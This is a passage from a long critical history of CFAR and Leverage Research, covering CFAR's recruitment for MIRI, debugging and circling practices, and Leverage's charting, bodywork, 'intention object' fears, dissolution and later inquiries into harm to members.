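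The 60% figure was a reader's guess, and nobody has published a breakdown of staff time or spending to support it. But the person best placed to dispute the estimate accepted it for the years when MIRI was hiring engineers.

### Could one workshop do both jobs?

A teacher of reasoning succeeds when students think better, whatever they conclude, but a recruiter for MIRI needs some of them to conclude that AI is dangerous and that they should work on it. Both can succeed if good reasoning leads to that conclusion, as many people at CFAR believed. That belief, however, makes it tempting to treat a student's continued doubt as a sign that the teaching has not yet worked.

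Readers raised concerns as soon as CFAR announced its new focus on AI safety. One supporter of AI safety work feared that people would face "even stronger pressure to accept community consensus" instead of being allowed to think the question through. This reader suggested splitting CFAR in two, as Open Philanthropy had split from GiveWell, with the organisation devoted to reasoning keeping the name. Someone who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least pretended to be, separate from MIRI. A more hostile reader suspected that AI had been the aim all along.

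Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff for a second organisation. She said CFAR would keep running its general workshops, partly because it valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and partly because it needed the fees. Another critic said that MIRI was as vulnerable as anyone to group loyalty, and doubted that CFAR's work was good enough to overcome it. CFAR replied that its best chance of overcoming group loyalty was to bring in good thinkers with different starting views, allegiances and styles of thought.

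Her defence has some force, because a field short of good judgement gains little from converts who repeat its conclusions. She also said she tried to answer people's questions about AI without worrying too much about which way her answers would sway them. Some people went from AI Risk for Computer Scientists to research outside MIRI, and others decided AI safety was not for them. She counted both as good outcomes.

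But deciding that a career is a poor fit is different from deciding that the danger is exaggerated. The applicant in 2019 accepted that even a two per cent chance of catastrophe within a century would justify a hundred people's careers, but he kept asking why he should believe the chance was that high. A MIRI staff member told him his questions showed that he did not really understand the risks. He also wondered why CFAR applied its techniques to AI and not to global warming, if they helped people think about frightening problems. He thought Shlegeris's comparison made no sense as an account of how technology develops, but he did not say so, partly because he thought it would not help him get the job.

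Shlegeris had asked for disagreement, and according to the applicant he often did so. But he was also the recruiter, so candidates had a reason to hold back their objections.

Circling made the applicant's position even more awkward. He understood that he should speak honestly about his feelings in front of people who might hire him. When staff asked him to practise on a personal problem, his biggest one was that he had no salary. Shlegeris disputed his description of circling but agreed that the situation was awkward, and said he tried to be as open with applicants as he could. In 2021 Salamon called it an error to use circling at a workshop where people were trying to get jobs, although she thought it had also brought great benefits there. She had come to think that it can do people real damage to explore their inner lives while trying to please someone with power over them.

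That October she also wrote that CFAR had fallen far short of a straightforward, sincere attempt to make people more rational. She said she had told different staff different stories about how their work would help save the world, and had adjusted the stories according to how they responded. By her account, she had said nothing she believed false but had withheld information to keep control. At a board member's request, she added that nobody had embezzled money and that she expected CFAR to rank in the less corrupt half of comparable American charities. In 2022 she said that in practice she had been trying to help MIRI recruit and had mostly not been trying to develop an art of rationality, which was much what critics had feared in 2016.

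### What the follow-ups could show

CFAR kept in touch with participants after its workshops and gathered statistics about them. One reader of the 2016 announcement recalled Salamon describing follow-up conversations in which person after person said they had done several new things since the workshop, but didn't know whether the workshop had anything to do with it. By this account, the connection came to seem obvious after many such conversations.

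The workshops' effect may have been real, but people who sign up for a course on changing how they think are probably already inclined to change their lives. Separating the effect of the teaching from that inclination would require comparing participants with similar applicants who did not attend, ideally with places assigned by lottery. A before-and-after survey cannot do this alone, however many people answer it. A new job or a better mood is also not the same as better reasoning. A more direct measure, in line with CFAR's own slogan, would be to score people's forecasts before the workshop and a year later.

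Recruitment figures would be even weaker evidence that the workshops improved people's reasoning. If MIRI hired someone it met at a workshop, that would show the workshop had reached a person MIRI wanted, but that person might have reasoned just as well before attending.

The employee who worked at CFAR from 2014 to 2016 said that it had tested its classes outside workshops much more in its early days. Staff hoped to return to longer-term development once they ran events more efficiently, though the employee doubted this at the time. CFAR did get much better at running events, but it used the time it saved to run more of them. Sabien thought it "really really bad" that CFAR had published no substantially new material in his last year or, as far as he knew, in the three years after that. He had joined several attempts to restart the work. Nobody blocked them, but CFAR never made them a priority.

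### Debugging between unequal people

The community used "debugging" to mean guided conversations meant to find and change a person's unhelpful beliefs or habits. Leverage Research used the word too. Its founder, Geoff Anders, taught goal factoring at many early CFAR workshops. Salamon said she had taught an earlier version of the technique before he did, and Sabien saw little resemblance between CFAR's version and Anders's psychological theory.

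Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described debugging in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She thought most of the techniques were good and had learned a lot from them, but she was concerned about who could use them on whom. A more senior person could tell someone that they were being defensive without accepting the same remark in return. Salamon did much of the debugging, and Taylor agreed with a friend's remark that every conversation with her turned into debugging. Taylor noted that therapists have a similar power over their clients, but that the norm in their profession is for people to get therapy from strangers. She had also heard that debugging got mixed up with conversations about conflicts at CFAR, which could end with someone leaving.

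Taylor did not work for CFAR, and part of this was second-hand. A commenter on her post, who used the name PhoenixFriend and wrote as a former CFAR employee, gave a harsher account. PhoenixFriend said that ordinary staff could hardly avoid being debugged by their leaders, who could avoid it themselves, and that this, combined with compulsory circling, made it hard to "maintain the privacy and integrity of your mind". Salamon was fairly sure she knew who PhoenixFriend was, but declined to say.

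She and Sabien answered at length, as did Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020. Tyre replied to the first few points and offered those replies as a fair sample of his generally negative reaction.

| PhoenixFriend's claim | Salamon | Sabien | Tyre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior staff could hardly avoid debugging by leaders | True of at least three people, probably not of most | Believable, but more extreme than anything he saw | False in Tyre's own case |
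| Staff had to attend circling | Deferred to Sabien's account | True, and he objected to it | Not addressed |
| Staff felt pressure to defer to Salamon | True, and a problem | Did not feel it, though her interest helped an idea to flourish | Deferred too readily early on |
| Staff grew apart from outside friends and family | Not her experience | The opposite of his experience | Not addressed |
| Leaders controlled staff by casting them in stories | Almost entirely false as a general claim | False as far as he knew | Not addressed |
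| Psychedelic use was common among leaders | Not covered in her main reply | Saw no sign of it | Saw no sign of it |

Sabien's experience of circling partly supports PhoenixFriend's account. He said the staff had built enough trust to discuss very intimate subjects. Then several new people joined without any introduction, and CFAR expected everyone to be as open as before. He stayed away for several months, until CFAR told him attending was part of the job.

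PhoenixFriend also said that at least four people who had worked in some capacity with CFAR or MIRI had suffered psychotic episodes. Tyre knew of no such case among CFAR's staff, past or present. Sabien could think of nobody he had worked with for more than twenty hours who had suffered one, but said the claim might be true if it covered the several hundred people closest to the two organisations. Nobody can compare the number with a base rate without knowing whom PhoenixFriend was counting.

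A guest instructor from 2014 and 2015 said that what they had seen or heard at the time supported what PhoenixFriend said about psychedelics. The employee from those years replied that they had never used psychedelics and did not believe there had been much pressure to use them.

Some of these denials conflict with PhoenixFriend's account less than they appear to. Tyre had asked for most of the debugging sessions, and Sabien said he had held a fairly secure position and was "relatively socially oblivious". Either could easily have missed pressure on somebody more junior. Another commenter suggested that staff might have hidden some behaviour from colleagues who would object. That is possible but hard to test, and the same explanation could be used to dismiss almost any denial.

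Salamon's concessions are the best evidence that some of the harm was real, since they were against her own interest. She said that CFAR had "sort of forced" debugging on at least three people, who visibly had to accept it as part of the job. She called this clearly wrong and predictably harmful, in ways that ethical guidelines for therapists had long recognised. She denied PhoenixFriend's claim that she had talked of "implanting an engine of desperation", though she had encouraged people to notice a "quiet desperation" they already felt. A CFAR colleague thought her first draft was too generous to PhoenixFriend and unfair to others who had worked there, so she rewrote it to stress her disagreements but kept the concessions.

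Scholl thought that about three cases was the right total and that they had done much less harm than debugging did at Leverage. He said most sessions were voluntary and fairly equal. Salamon replied that he was understating how many people were affected and how badly, especially in the early years. One early, peripheral staff member had left CFAR for a mental institution. Salamon said workplace stress had definitely contributed, as had a pre-existing condition, and that CFAR's use of debugging and trial periods plausibly had too. Her best guess was that the damage per person in CFAR's early years was about a tenth of that in the worst-affected parts of Leverage.

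Three people is a large share of an organisation this small. Tyre said CFAR never had more than ten or eleven people at once. In the comments on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), Sabien listed everyone he could remember working at CFAR between October 2015 and October 2018, including part-timers. His list has 23 names, so three people would be about one in eight. Tyre inferred from CFAR's size that it had essentially no "rank and file". Unreal disagreed, remembering a clear social hierarchy beneath the official equality, but also thought CFAR was neither a cult nor comparable to Leverage.

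Salamon acknowledged that people with power tend to underestimate how bad it is to lack it. She offered to find email addresses for past and present staff if someone the staff trusted would survey them anonymously. Such a survey could establish how common the problem was, which is impossible to judge from the accounts of a few people who chose to comment.

### Brent Dill

In September 2018 people in the rationalist community publicly discussed accusations of abuse against Brent Dill, who had worked for CFAR as a volunteer or contractor and had friends on its staff. CFAR said little about these connections in its first statements. In March 2019 it published a fuller account, written mainly by Scholl with Salamon's help, in which it admitted serious failures.

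According to a commenter on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, CFAR's stated position was that its leaders had not known about the abuse, had taken quick and final action once they did, and should have found out sooner. Another commenter said that people representing CFAR had noticed bad things happening, which continued anyway. Salamon replied that she had never thought abuse was acceptable, but should have been "much quicker on the uptake about Brent".

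Sabien offered one explanation of how colleagues could have missed it. He came to believe that Dill had used him as a shield, perhaps unconsciously, by never behaving badly in front of him. Others had seen gross misbehaviour but assumed that Sabien already knew, so they did not tell him. In a small circle, people who assume that everyone already knows about a problem may fail to warn those who could act on it.

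Scholl said he and Salamon had probably spent more than a hundred hours on the report, much of it looking for ways they might be protecting CFAR, and he thought the result made CFAR look guiltier than it was. One critic, who had privately urged CFAR's leaders to say more, accepted that the final account was candid. But CFAR must have known much of what it disclosed six months before disclosing it, and its 2019 progress report at first left the case out. After the critic complained, CFAR added that it had reformed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies. The critic wanted to know exactly what had changed and suggested that someone outside CFAR check.

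### Why CFAR did not achieve more

In 2022 Salamon suggested reasons why CFAR had not made more progress on an art of rationality. One was that teachers find it hard to tell which techniques work. Another was that many settings reward people more for managing others than for reasoning well. By her own account, she handled CFAR's staff with carefully chosen stories, which is an example of the second problem.

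Unreal put more weight on the difficulty of the task. Few people may have had the right qualities, and nobody knew quite what those qualities were. The benefits of training might take ten years to appear, so a teacher who looked for quick progress could easily change the course for the worse. CFAR also had to judge which participants deserved more of its time, in a community where many people based their self-worth on their intelligence and took such judgements badly. But Unreal also thought a lack of courage had held CFAR back.

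By late 2021 CFAR had reorganised. It paid staff by the hour and let both staff and graduates of its instructor training use its venue and money for projects they cared about. Salamon said CFAR now took more care not to let her or anyone else speak for the whole group. When a reader asked in 2022 whether CFAR still existed, she replied while at a small experimental workshop. By then the core staff had shrunk to four people, all part-time.

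More recently, someone who had worked at CFAR in 2013 said the teaching aimed to give people an inner freedom to think and act, which lets them take on more ambitious projects. CFAR replied that this description fit its current work about "5 out of 10". The newer teaching puts more emphasis on being receptive to the world and noticing one's own tastes.

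## Leverage Research, 2011 to 2019

Former CFAR staff compared their own troubles with those at Leverage Research, which mostly studied human psychology and was not an AI safety laboratory. In its first few years its members considered working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, but ruled it out as too dangerous. Leverage still hired from the same communities as MIRI and CFAR, met recruits at the same events and raised money from some of the same donors. In October 2021 a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, published the first detailed public account of life there and of the harm she said it had done her.

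Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, had discovered the rationalists through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. She volunteered at EA Global, an effective altruist conference, and several organisations tried to hire her. She told Laurenson that she chose Leverage because its people seemed the most intellectually disciplined. In a draft history, Leverage Research (2023) blamed its conflict with effective altruists mainly on competition for talented people, and its conflict with rationalists on competition for donors. It had raised $8,000 from a MIRI donor in 2013, and later received grants from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

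"Leverage 1.0" now refers to the group as it existed until June 2019, to distinguish it from the smaller organisation that kept the name Leverage Research. At its largest, Leverage 1.0 had about 45 people in several linked organisations, including Paradigm Academy, a for-profit training company.

### Recruiting people who would persist

Leverage did not usually advertise jobs. Its staff searched many communities and travelled abroad to find people who could persist despite opposition, accept large changes in their worldview and do well among colleagues who disagreed. Leverage concedes that these criteria excluded many talented people, and that the best candidates it found often lacked useful skills and experience.

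Leverage selected for persistence in the face of outside objections, rather than for agreement in the ordinary sense. Its members included neoreactionaries, who were part of a right-wing movement that grew up online, and feminists who argued with them. But people who keep going when outsiders object may also be slow to listen when the outsiders are right. Such a group will keep more of its members in a bad year, including some who would be better off leaving.

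James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics and had grown disillusioned with academia, entered Leverage's recruitment process in 2016. A recruiter gave him the standard warning from the staff handbook that self-improvement could be painful and that everyone should expect serious emotional challenges. The recruiter then listed side effects that Leverage's techniques appeared to cause, including severe depression and paranoia.

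The warning was unusually frank for an employer, but it did not cover what happened to Dama. He moved across the country in 2017 to join a startup incubator, planning to learn the psychology on the side. The incubator soon fell apart, and he began working full-time in the psychology programme, which he thought would be temporary. By then he was living in Leverage's building, where he sometimes heard screams and hysterical crying through the walls. Colleagues assured him that these were standard results of the programme. The warning made that answer easier to accept because it had presented distress as part of the process, but it gave recruits no way to tell when the distress had gone too far.

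The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme for young people. Leverage and Paradigm contributed staff time and other resources, partly to find people to hire, and Leverage hired four of the eighteen fellows. In the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous post on LessWrong, one former fellow said that some of the fellows, perhaps most, did not know Leverage was involved. This person also thought the programme had included a good deal of social and psychological experimentation without the fellows' informed consent.

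Leverage Research says that participants reported very positive experiences. A defender of Leverage said that it could not release the fellows' survey answers because they belonged to the Centre. Even if the answers were as good as Leverage says, fellows who enjoyed their summer might still have wanted to know that a prospective employer was helping to run it.

### Connection Theory and charting

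Geoff Anders developed Connection Theory in 2008, before he had any staff. According to the theory, people act to achieve basic goals. If someone keeps doing something that does them no good, some belief must be making it look like a way to reach a goal. Changing that belief should change the behaviour.

Charting was the method for finding the belief. The person described what they noticed in their own mind, often with a colleague's help, and one of them drew boxes for beliefs, goals and actions and linked them with arrows. Nevin Freeman used it on the discomfort he felt when walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced the feeling to beliefs about how society labels some people as creepy, and talked these over until he felt the beliefs had changed. He remembers waves of tingling and relaxation, and he was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards. Another researcher charted her beliefs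 about the cluster headaches she had suffered since childhood. More than eight years later, she told Laurenson the headaches were much better.

People had objected to Connection Theory early on. A reader of *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things* (2021), an essay by a former employee named Cathleen, recalled an exchange in which Anders said the theory made no general predictions, but he thought it could predict a person well given a detailed map of that person's beliefs. PJ Eby, a commenter who had read widely in psychology and self-help, replied that anyone who spends that long studying one person will predict them well, whatever theory they hold. Such successes were therefore no evidence that Connection Theory was true.

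Leverage's staff argued that very large effects could be recognised without controlled experiments. Anders asked Tyler Alterman to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again. He asked whether Alterman would need a randomised trial to believe that the pills had caused it. Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, came to agree that researchers who looked for very large effects could find things that scientists were missing.

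The argument works for floating because people never float without a pill. But anxiety and headaches, the complaints Leverage applied its tools to, come and go, and they often improve when a person expects them to. Someone who tries a new method when they feel bad will often feel better soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. Controlled trials exist to separate such cases from real cures.

Leverage had ruled out AI research. The group worked on itself because it hoped to start a cycle of self-improvement in people, like the one Yudkowsky feared in machines. In 2011 and 2012, some members suggested that if they learned enough about people, they could improve themselves, which would make them better at learning about people, and so on.

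### Trainers, housing and secrecy

*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* reports that employees were expected to have charting or debugging sessions with a "trainer", who was both their manager and their therapist, and to train others in turn. Its author knew people outside Leverage who said charting had helped them greatly. Some who had done a lot of it inside described dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from oneself, which they had found hard to reverse.

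Leverage's representative called the claim about trainers inaccurate and said nobody had ever had to accept charting or debugging. Someone replied in the same discussion that individual trainers had created a strong expectation, whatever the official policy was. These descriptions could both be true, because a member may feel unable to refuse a session if the person offering it also assesses their performance, even when the rules allow refusal. Salamon admitted that CFAR had put at least three of its staff in that position.

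Leaving Leverage was harder than leaving an ordinary job, because anyone who fell out with a manager could lose a job, a home and most of their friends at about the same time. Perhaps half the members lived in an Oakland apartment building that Leverage ran, and the group especially encouraged newcomers to live there. Some foreign members depended on Leverage for their visas. A visitor who spent a couple of months there in 2014 said people worked about 80 hours a week.

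Members also had to be careful about what they told outsiders. Leverage Research says it adopted secrecy rules in April 2012 to protect members' privacy and because others might misuse its research, especially if it found a way to make people rapidly more capable. During a training programme in 2015, Anders told established members to hide certain information from the trainees and told the trainees to try to discover it. The established members won, even though both groups lived in the same building.

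The anonymous author said that members signed agreements forbidding them to publish almost anything, and that one person received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. Leverage's representative answered that members needed permission to post long pieces online until 2016, but that most requests were granted. From 2016, the representative said, members could write freely about anything unrelated to their work. By either account, a member who was struggling had good reason to hesitate before describing the work to a friend or doctor outside Leverage.

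Secrecy also protected the research from criticism. A psychologist who had seen the pill argument in 2015 could have pointed out its flaw. Leverage had members with scientific training, but few had professional training in psychology or therapy.

### Bodywork

Bodywork became a major part of the psychology programme in 2017. At Leverage the word usually meant light touch and close attention that seemed to change a person's state of mind, rather than massage. An influential funder had introduced some members to an energy healer in 2015. In 2017 the funder sent another practitioner, whom Laurenson calls David, and Leverage made David a visiting lecturer after a demonstration.

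Dama had seen the technique during his recruitment. He said that after a very light touch he felt as though he had woken from a month's sleep, and that coffee made him jittery, though he normally drank it two or three times a day. Other sessions went badly, and one employee reported being extremely nauseous for several days after David pressed on their chest. David did not respond to Laurenson, but someone who knows him told her that his time at Leverage had traumatised him.

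Crotteau became known for her skill at bodywork. She and others combined it with charting. One colleague charted a person while Crotteau touched them and tried to read what was on their mind. Members hoped to reach parts of the mind that introspection alone could not. They also began to find the same images in one another. During one session Anders pictured a warehouse with packages moving on conveyor belts, and when he described it, Crotteau and another colleague exclaimed that they had found it too. Anders thought this was strange, though colleagues who live together and discuss their sessions have many chances to pick up each other's images without noticing.

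Bodywork also blurred boundaries between colleagues by giving them a professional reason to touch each other. In April 2018 an employee in a relationship with Anders learned that he had secretly begun another with a colleague who was his bodywork partner. Anders told Laurenson in tears that this was the worst thing he had done, and that he had reasoned much less well during that period, perhaps because of the psychological experiments. Leverage had no policy on relationships between staff. Many members believed that Anders's romantic life affected who received money and other support.

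On 4 July 2018 Crotteau called a meeting about safety. Members had begun to describe people who could not work after a session as "taken out", and to call it an "emergency" when colleagues were screaming or convulsing and needed hours or days of help. She brought a list of ill effects, and her colleagues added to it.

| Source | Effects listed |
|---|---|
| Warning to recruits, 2016 | Twitching, shaking, severe depression, paranoia, dreams and nightmares, sexual arousal |
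| Crotteau's list for people receiving bodywork | Bad headaches, fever, nausea, fear, feeling overwhelmed, being unable to be around people |
| Crotteau's list for people giving it | Bad headaches, exhaustion, nausea, "metaphysical unease" |
| Added by colleagues at the meeting | Panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears, rashes, allergic reactions, aversion to touch, persistent unpleasant images |

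Many of these complaints are common, and nobody had kept the records needed to show that bodywork caused them. There were no such records for the benefits either, yet Leverage had built a programme on them. Crotteau recommended slowing the research down.

Soon afterwards Anders rebuked her. She remembers him suggesting that she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment. He said he had thought that she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Laurenson gives money as another reason for haste. Bodywork impressed funders quickly, and a year earlier Anders had promised Peter Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled in their field, within three years.

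Whatever Anders's motive was, the research did not slow down. Leverage answered to no ethics committee or licensing body, so nobody outside the group could have stopped the research. Crotteau thought about leaving, but she expected things to get much worse and did not want to abandon her colleagues. Several others told Laurenson that they too had done things they thought psychologically dangerous because they cared about one another and wanted Leverage to survive.

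### Fear of contagion

In August 2018, people at a group meeting that included new employees began to discuss whether the research had run into "magic". Crotteau cried while newcomers tried to take it in. Members were reading about the occult, and some were trying to sense information about each other from several feet away. Freeman proposed a simple test in which one person would stand behind a wall and another would only have to say whether anyone was there. Colleagues brought him examples that they thought proved the technique worked, but he could always think of another way they might have got the information.

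Members used the term "intention objects" for things they perceived in the mind's eye that sometimes seemed to have a will of their own. Some preferred to call them demons. The researchers had divided into small groups, and beliefs varied a great deal even within a group, but members of at least two groups decided that some of these objects were contagious. Dama, who had experience modelling diseases, helped develop a model in which the objects spread like a virus and took hold through a person's emotional weaknesses. On that theory, people could protect themselves by finding and treating their weaknesses.

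Members who searched their own minds and each other's for vulnerabilities were likely to find some, and each discovery renewed their fear. The theory also made an ordinary friendship look like a danger to other people. Tee Barnett's group told him that he was unknowingly passing objects to them and that they could sense it. They asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the group, because he drew the line at "being controlled on that basis".

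Barnett could not show that he was uninfected, because his colleagues' feelings were the only test. He also saw why the two sides could not compromise. A person who believes in germs will want to avoid someone who is ill, and someone who has never heard of germs will find this baffling and insulting. Members later called these months in late 2018 the Intention War.

### Dissolution

Anders ended the project on 30 June 2019. He had recently spoken to a leader of the psychology programme who seemed worn down and miserable. He called everyone to a room where photographs on the wall showed who worked with whom, told them that the group no longer fulfilled its function, and cried as he took the photographs down. Members were given a month's notice, and some received a little money for the transition. In July, Leverage announced on its website only that the groups were splitting off to run their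 own projects, according to a copy of the notice that a reader posted in *Leverage Research shutting down* on the EA Forum.

Leverage Research gives three reasons for the failure. Anders could recruit, raise money and drive research but had little management skill or experience. Teams drifted apart as the group grew. The work on intention objects then divided the teams further and seemed to be hurting some of the people doing it. Leverage thinks the project might have continued if any one of these had been different.

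This diagnosis is plausible, but it mostly explains why the project ended rather than why people came to harm. Better coordination would have helped Leverage last longer, but it would not have separated the roles of manager and therapist, and it might have exposed more members to the same methods.

### The accounts of 2021

The anonymous post about Leverage appeared in September 2021, when Anders was seeking money for new work. Its author had befriended several members between 2016 and 2018, had not been harmed, and knew some people who felt severely damaged and others who thought the project deeply worthwhile. The author described how Leverage worked and compared this with a published checklist for high-demand groups. According to the post, members aimed to take over American or world government to improve it, and thought no other organisation had a plan that could save the world.

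The second belief may have made the first seem more reasonable, and both made it harder to leave. If only one group can save the world, almost any hardship inside it seems worth enduring, and quitting means giving up on that goal as well as a job. The author feared that effective altruists were prone to this error because they often expect a few projects to matter far more than the rest.

Curzi's essay followed on 13 October. She described months of nearly constant terror that others would invade her mind, and hours of prayer on most nights to rid herself of "demons" she thought she had picked up from colleagues. She said she had many of the after-effects that people report after leaving cults, as well as symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. She also mentioned séances and said she believed at least one person had suffered a "psychic break".

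In the discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, the visitor from 2014 confirmed parts of Curzi's account and found the rest consistent with what they had seen. Members believed they could change human nature almost at will and turn themselves into people like Elon Musk. The visitor rated several organisations by how much they distorted people's sense of reality, giving Leverage about 9 and the others, including MIRI and CFAR, about 7 at most. These were one person's impressions from a short stay, and the visitor heard no talk of demons, which began years later. Jessica Taylor soon made her own comparison of Leverage and MIRI.

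Anders wrote on LessWrong that he was deeply sorry and did not plan to defend himself. He called Curzi's essay "basically honest" and said it had taken great courage. In a later letter he offered to repay what employees had spent on therapy, named intermediaries for anyone who did not want to approach Leverage directly, and promised to publish more about the research. He also announced that Leverage would publicly dissociate itself from the rationalist community. By 2023 Leverage Research accepted that Curzi's negative experiences were genuine but disputed much of the substance of her account. Its draft history does not specify which of her statements it rejects.

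Former colleagues who talked to Laurenson mostly supported Curzi, and some were grateful to her, but many thought she had described other people inaccurately. Some agreed that members had used the word "séance" but felt Curzi had misrepresented the activity. One person from Curzi's working group respected her experience but said many of her specific claims were the opposite of what had happened. The small groups differed so much that two members could honestly give conflicting descriptions of the same year.

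The longest defence came from Cathleen, who had run Leverage's operations. Her *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things* argues that anyone who seriously explores the mind should expect to find very strange things. Leverage considers hers the most accurate account so far, but also counts her and Curzi among the few members who had very negative experiences. People who suffered at Leverage therefore did not all draw the same conclusion. Her argument helps explain why the research took such odd turns, but does less to explain why the group kept going after the meeting of July 2018.

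Another participant remembered kind, thoughtful people and the best intellectual environment of their life. The worst part for them was hostility from effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. The participant also knew of at least two former employees who had seriously bad experiences.

Both sides had reasons to speak selectively. When the group broke up, Anders asked members to sign an agreement whose first point was to be generally positive about each other. Curzi wrote that he asked her at least three times and told her each time that everyone else had signed. Matthew Fallshaw, who later led Leverage's inquiry, told former members that just over half of them had signed, though Anders may never have asked some of the people in that count. On the other side, several rationalists offered $100,000 for information about Leverage. According to LessWrong, they at first wanted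 negative information and later accepted positive information too.

### What the inquiry could establish

Leverage began its own inquiry after Curzi's essay, and Anders published the findings in 2022. Fallshaw, a board member of Leverage's sister company Paradigm, led the team, which contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15, several of them at length. According to the summary on LessWrong, almost all of the 15 described their time as positive overall, and many said they had learned a lot and made valuable friends. A small minority could not say whether the good outweighed the bad. Most disagreed with Curzi's general picture of Leverage but thought she was trying to describe her own experience honestly.

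Fallshaw's team estimated that three to five of about 43 members (7% to 12%) might have had very negative experiences overall, particularly between 2017 and 2019. The team based this estimate partly on what interviewees said about colleagues, and two-thirds of the people it contacted gave no interview.

The missing interviews matter because people who felt harmed had more reason to avoid being interviewed. They would have been confiding in a board member of a linked company about an organisation that Anders still ran. If 28 of the 43 members were never interviewed and a quarter of those 28 had a very bad time, that group alone would include seven people who did. Nobody knows the true proportion, and some people probably stayed silent because they were content or busy.

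Using 43 as the total also makes the problem look smaller, because some members worked on other projects or avoided the Intention War altogether. Judging how dangerous the psychology programme was would require knowing how many people took part in bodywork and the research on intention objects, and how many of them were harmed. Leverage's published figures do not count these participants separately.

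For these reasons the estimate is a poor upper bound on the harm. It is still fairly good evidence that some harm occurred, because even people with an interest in a low number concluded that Curzi was probably not alone. Leverage Research later restated the estimate more firmly, saying that three to five people "had very negative experiences".

The team also identified seven mistakes:

- disdain for conventional wisdom
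- the lack of a specific vision
- too little central organisation
- too much tolerance of conflict
- too little contact with the public
- too little attention to whether the work suited each person
- too much reliance on psychological solutions

The first and last of the seven headings are serious admissions for a group built on original psychology. None of the seven covers the power managers held when they also acted as therapists, or Anders's relationships with his staff.

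Crotteau and Dama both took part, hoping that the inquiry would lead Leverage to hold itself accountable. They were bitterly disappointed, as were several other former members, and now feel that it "whitewashed" what had happened. But one LessWrong reader, who reported a painful experience of their own with Leverage, thought Fallshaw had described the structural problems accurately and found his estimate plausible. The reader did wish he had put more emphasis on the fact that people with bad experiences had not come forward.

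### Laurenson's investigation

Laurenson, who had never worked for Leverage, published the fullest outside account in 2026. She persuaded people on several sides of the dispute to speak on the record, including Anders, Freeman, Crotteau and Dama. A lawyer reviewed the article. She had first planned it for *New York Magazine* but withdrew it and published it herself.

Laurenson discloses much about her personal connections to the story. Dama, one of her sources, is a close friend, and she gave a toast at his wedding to Crotteau in 2024. A coaching business that Crotteau founded with Barnett has featured her work. Her donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported Leverage. She believes in God, has sensed things that seemed "demonic" to her in the company of some former members, and thinks those experiences helped her sources to trust her. A more sceptical reporter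 might have pressed them harder on whether the objects were real, but fewer people might have been willing to talk. Curzi declined to comment, as did every funder Laurenson approached.

Laurenson's main correction concerns the alleged psychotic break. She contacted the person Curzi had most likely meant, who denied having one and said their strange way of talking was normal in the psychology programme at the time. The person's boss remembered them working normally throughout. Laurenson found no claim that a professional had diagnosed anyone at Leverage with psychosis, and concluded there was little evidence for it.

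This is better evidence than the rumour it replaces, because she asked the person concerned, but it does not settle what happened to every member. In the discussion of the anonymous post, one reader said that friends often miss fairly obvious psychotic episodes. The reader's acquaintance had said that God was speaking to him through his cereal box, and a mutual friend took it for a metaphor. People at Leverage talked seriously about demons, so colleagues there would have found it especially hard to tell whether someone was ill. They could have missed a real illness, or mistaken the group's ordinary way of speaking for a symptom.

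The evidence of lasting distress is stronger, because it comes from people describing themselves. Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive and has trouble working. In 2018, after he had helped a girlfriend through an emergency, he again had the nightmares and other symptoms of earlier years. He then began to recover what seemed to be memories of childhood abuse, though he knew that such memories are unreliable. A trained therapist would have known this too and could have slowed the process down, but his colleagues were researchers who had their own theories to test.

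Crotteau finds her condition hard to describe in ordinary English and says that Leverage severely damaged her "energy body". Neither she nor Dama feels fully recovered, and some other former members say much the same. Dama had suffered from nightmares long before he joined, so nobody can know how he would have fared elsewhere. But he got worse during the work, and at the time the group had no one independent he could turn to.

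Even so, many members valued what they had learned. Freeman still thinks his colleagues were investigating something real and would eventually have understood it. He founded a successful cryptocurrency company while he was there, and others went on to start magazines and businesses. Crotteau herself remembers the early years as idyllic.

### The reforms

After June 2019, the organisation that kept the Leverage name became much smaller, and had five staff when LessWrong described it. The staff no longer live together, and Leverage introduced defined jobs, clear lines of management, set working hours and a separation between work and private life. The staff turned mainly to the history of science, starting with early research on electricity, and now publish their results.

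From 2021 Leverage also limited donations to $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations, so that its growth would depend on how well the public understood its work. It made an exception for the Thiel Foundation, which agreed to give $135,000 a year, less than a third of the expected budget. An organisation with many small donors has less need to impress any one of them with rapid progress, and that need was part of the pressure in 2018.

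The reforms deal with most of the conditions that made Leverage hard to leave, but Anders still runs it. In 2021 its representative said it still had no policy on who could date whom, though she expected to develop one. Leverage has stopped doing new psychological research, but it distributes charting and belief reporting, a related technique for testing what one believes, so that others can experiment with them. It has promised to include warnings about the dangers, though its draft history calls the study of self-improvement "broadly safe to explore", partly because progress is so difficult.

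Leverage's new rules also do not cover the people who left. Many former members of the psychology programme became independent coaches and taught its methods to private clients. Laurenson first arranged to meet Anders in early 2021 because she worried about the effects those methods might have as they spread.

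## Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and the replies to it

Jessica Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* within days of Curzi's essay on Leverage. She had stayed quiet for years out of fear, and found it easier to write after LessWrong's readers received Curzi's essay well. She also wanted to answer a commentator who had praised established rationalist communities for having norms that prevented the kind of harm Curzi described. Taylor thought that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019. She did not want to argue about which was worse, and she considered herself one of the many people who had contributed to the problem.

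### Choosing MIRI over Google

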